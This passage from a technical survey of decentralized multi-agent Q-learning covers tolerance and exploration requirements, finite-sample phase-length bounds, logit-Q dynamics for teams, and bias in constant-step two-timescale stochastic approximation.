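The first figure reflects the random starting policies, since 4 of the 16 combinations are equilibria. The share stayed above 98% after about 40,000 steps, when each player had finished only a few phases. This happened even though the theory guarantees as few as 2,500 undisturbed steps after a cluster of changes. In that time, a player tries its disfavored action in the rarer state about 20 times, which still leaves the older evidence with almost a fifth of the weight. The test covers one very small game and does not include a version with shrinking rates, so it does not measure how much the constant rate contributes.

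### What the guarantees require

The tolerance d must be positive to allow for noise in the estimates, but smaller than the smallest nonzero gap between the correct Q-values of two actions in the same state. With a larger d, an agent could accept a worse policy. The exploration rates must also be low enough that the agents' random choices hardly change each other's Q-values.

In the stag hunt, the smallest gap is 5, the difference between 10 and 5 when the partner hunts stag. With d = 2.5, Arslan and Yüksel's conditions allow exploration to change a Q-value by less than 1.25. A partner's exploration lowers the value of stag by 55ε, so ε must be below about 0.023. Yongacoglu and colleagues allow half as much change, which requires ε below about 0.011. An agent that does not know the payoffs, or even that it has a partner, cannot work out these limits. A designer can choose very low values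 to be safe, but a lower tolerance requires more accurate estimates, and lower exploration makes those estimates slower to obtain.

The proof requires far stricter settings than the simulation suggests. With the simulation's settings, the proof's lower bound on the chance of reaching an equilibrium within two clusters of changes is 0.2¹⁶, or about 7 × 10⁻¹². The bound assumes that both players must make one particular choice at each of up to four opportunities per cluster, and that each such choice may have a probability of only 0.2. To guarantee equilibrium 95% of the time, the chance of leaving it over the same period would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹³, which would require a learning rate far below 0.08. The theorem therefore proves that suitable settings exist, but a designer has to find workable ones by experiment.

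Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*, derived explicit requirements for phases that follow an agreed timetable. Their version of Arslan and Yüksel's algorithm keeps the learning rate constant within each phase. The required rate depends on the smallest gap between Q-values and on the mixing time, neither of which the agents know.

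The required phase length depends on how rarely the agents visit the rarest combination of a state and an action. In the worst case, it includes a factor of

(A/ε)^(NH + 1)

where A is the largest number of actions available to any agent, N is the number of agents, and H is the number of steps the agents may need to get from one state to another. With two actions, ε = 0.1 and H = 1, this factor is 8,000 for two agents, 160,000 for three and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for ten. The growth is exponential because reaching some state may require all the agents to explore in the right way at the same time. If ordinary play already visits every state often, much shorter phases are enough.

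The number of phases can also be large. Suppose two agents with an inertia of 0.5 always know their best responses exactly, and one switch by the right agent leads to an equilibrium. With two states and two actions, each agent has four deterministic policies, and the bound of Gao and colleagues guarantees a 95% chance of equilibrium after 48 phases. With ten states, each agent has 1,024 policies, and the bound rises to about 12,300 phases.

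Gao and colleagues also analyze a version with linear function approximation for games too large for tables. It reaches a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which each policy is a best response only according to the approximate Q-values.

Players using these algorithms can fail to settle in games that are not weakly acyclic. In matching pennies, for example, they would keep switching policies from phase to phase. Yongacoglu and colleagues expect their method to extend to general games if the aim is only to reach a set of policies that the players' best responses never leave. In matching pennies, that set contains all four combinations of actions, so the guarantee would rule nothing out.

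### Learning at two speeds

Agents can also keep the environment nearly fixed by updating different quantities at different speeds, without freezing any of them. Exploration phases make the policies change slowly compared with the Q-values. In other methods, the agents quickly adjust their play to values that change slowly. Muhammed Sayin and colleagues proved in 2021 that an algorithm of the second kind converges in zero-sum games with two players and several states.

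Donmez, Unlu and Sayin (2023), in *Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams*, apply the idea to teams, in which all agents receive the same reward. Each agent sees the others' actions and keeps a Q-value for every state and every combination of the agents' actions. The agents treat the Q-values for the current state as the payoffs of a single-round game. In one version, one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action, using a softmax rule with a constant temperature and assuming that the others will repeat their last actions in that state. The learning rate for the Q-values shrinks slightly faster than 1/n, so these payoffs change more and more slowly relative to the agents' play.

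If the payoffs were fixed, the long-run share of each combination of actions would be proportional to exp(payoff/temperature). In Claus and Boutilier's game with a penalty of −100, the new agents at a temperature of 1 would play the two combinations with a payoff of 10 in about 99.97% of rounds together. Independent learners in the same game were virtually certain to settle on the combination with a payoff of 2. The new agents avoid this because they evaluate each combination separately.

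Donmez and colleagues proved that, with probability one, the agents' estimated joint policy ends up close to the best possible one for the team, not just to some equilibrium. A limited error may remain. In versions that let agents revise at the same time, simultaneous revisions cause part of this error, and that part shrinks if agents revise less often. The result extends to some games where the agents' rewards differ, but only if a single agent controls the transitions between states.

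Methods of this kind usually rely on shrinking rates, with the ratio of the slow rate to the fast one falling to zero. Lamouri, Baudry and Gast (2026), in *The Bias of Nonlinear Two-Time-scale Stochastic Approximation under Constant Step-Sizes*, studied what happens when both rates are constant. Let α be the fast rate and β the slow one. For both the fast and the slow estimates, the long-run mean squared error and the bias are at most of order

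α + β²/α²

The second term arises because the fast estimate lags behind a target that the slow estimate keeps moving. It is no larger than the first if β is at most α^1.5, which is 0.001 for α = 0.01. The first term remains no matter how small β is.

In a simple example, a fast estimate x with learning rate α follows noisy rewards with mean 0 and variance 1, and a slow estimate y with learning rate β follows the absolute value of x. The correct value of both is 0, but x keeps fluctuating, so its absolute value is positive on average. With normally distributed rewards, y ends up near 0.18 at α = 0.1 and near 0.057 at α = 0.01, even if β is tiny. If y followed the square of x instead, it would end up near 0.053 and 0.005. The corner in the absolute value makes the bias proportional to √α instead of α, just as a tie between best actions does in Q-learning.

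Lamouri and colleagues proved that the order α cannot be improved in general for either the mean squared error or the bias. For linear problems, however, earlier work had shown that the slow estimate's mean squared error is only of order β + α².

Their theorems allow the data to depend on the current estimates, which Zhang and Xie's results for constant-rate Q-learning do not. The data must change gradually with the estimates, so a softmax policy can qualify, but an ε-greedy policy cannot because it switches actions abruptly. The theorems also assume that, without noise, the updates would converge to the same solution from any starting point. That excludes games with several equilibria and games in which learners cycle, so the bound does not guarantee convergence in general games. It is unclear whether the term β²/α² is always necessary. The example in which Lamouri and colleagues found it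 breaks one of the assumptions about the slow estimate, and they suspect that removing the term would take a very different analysis.
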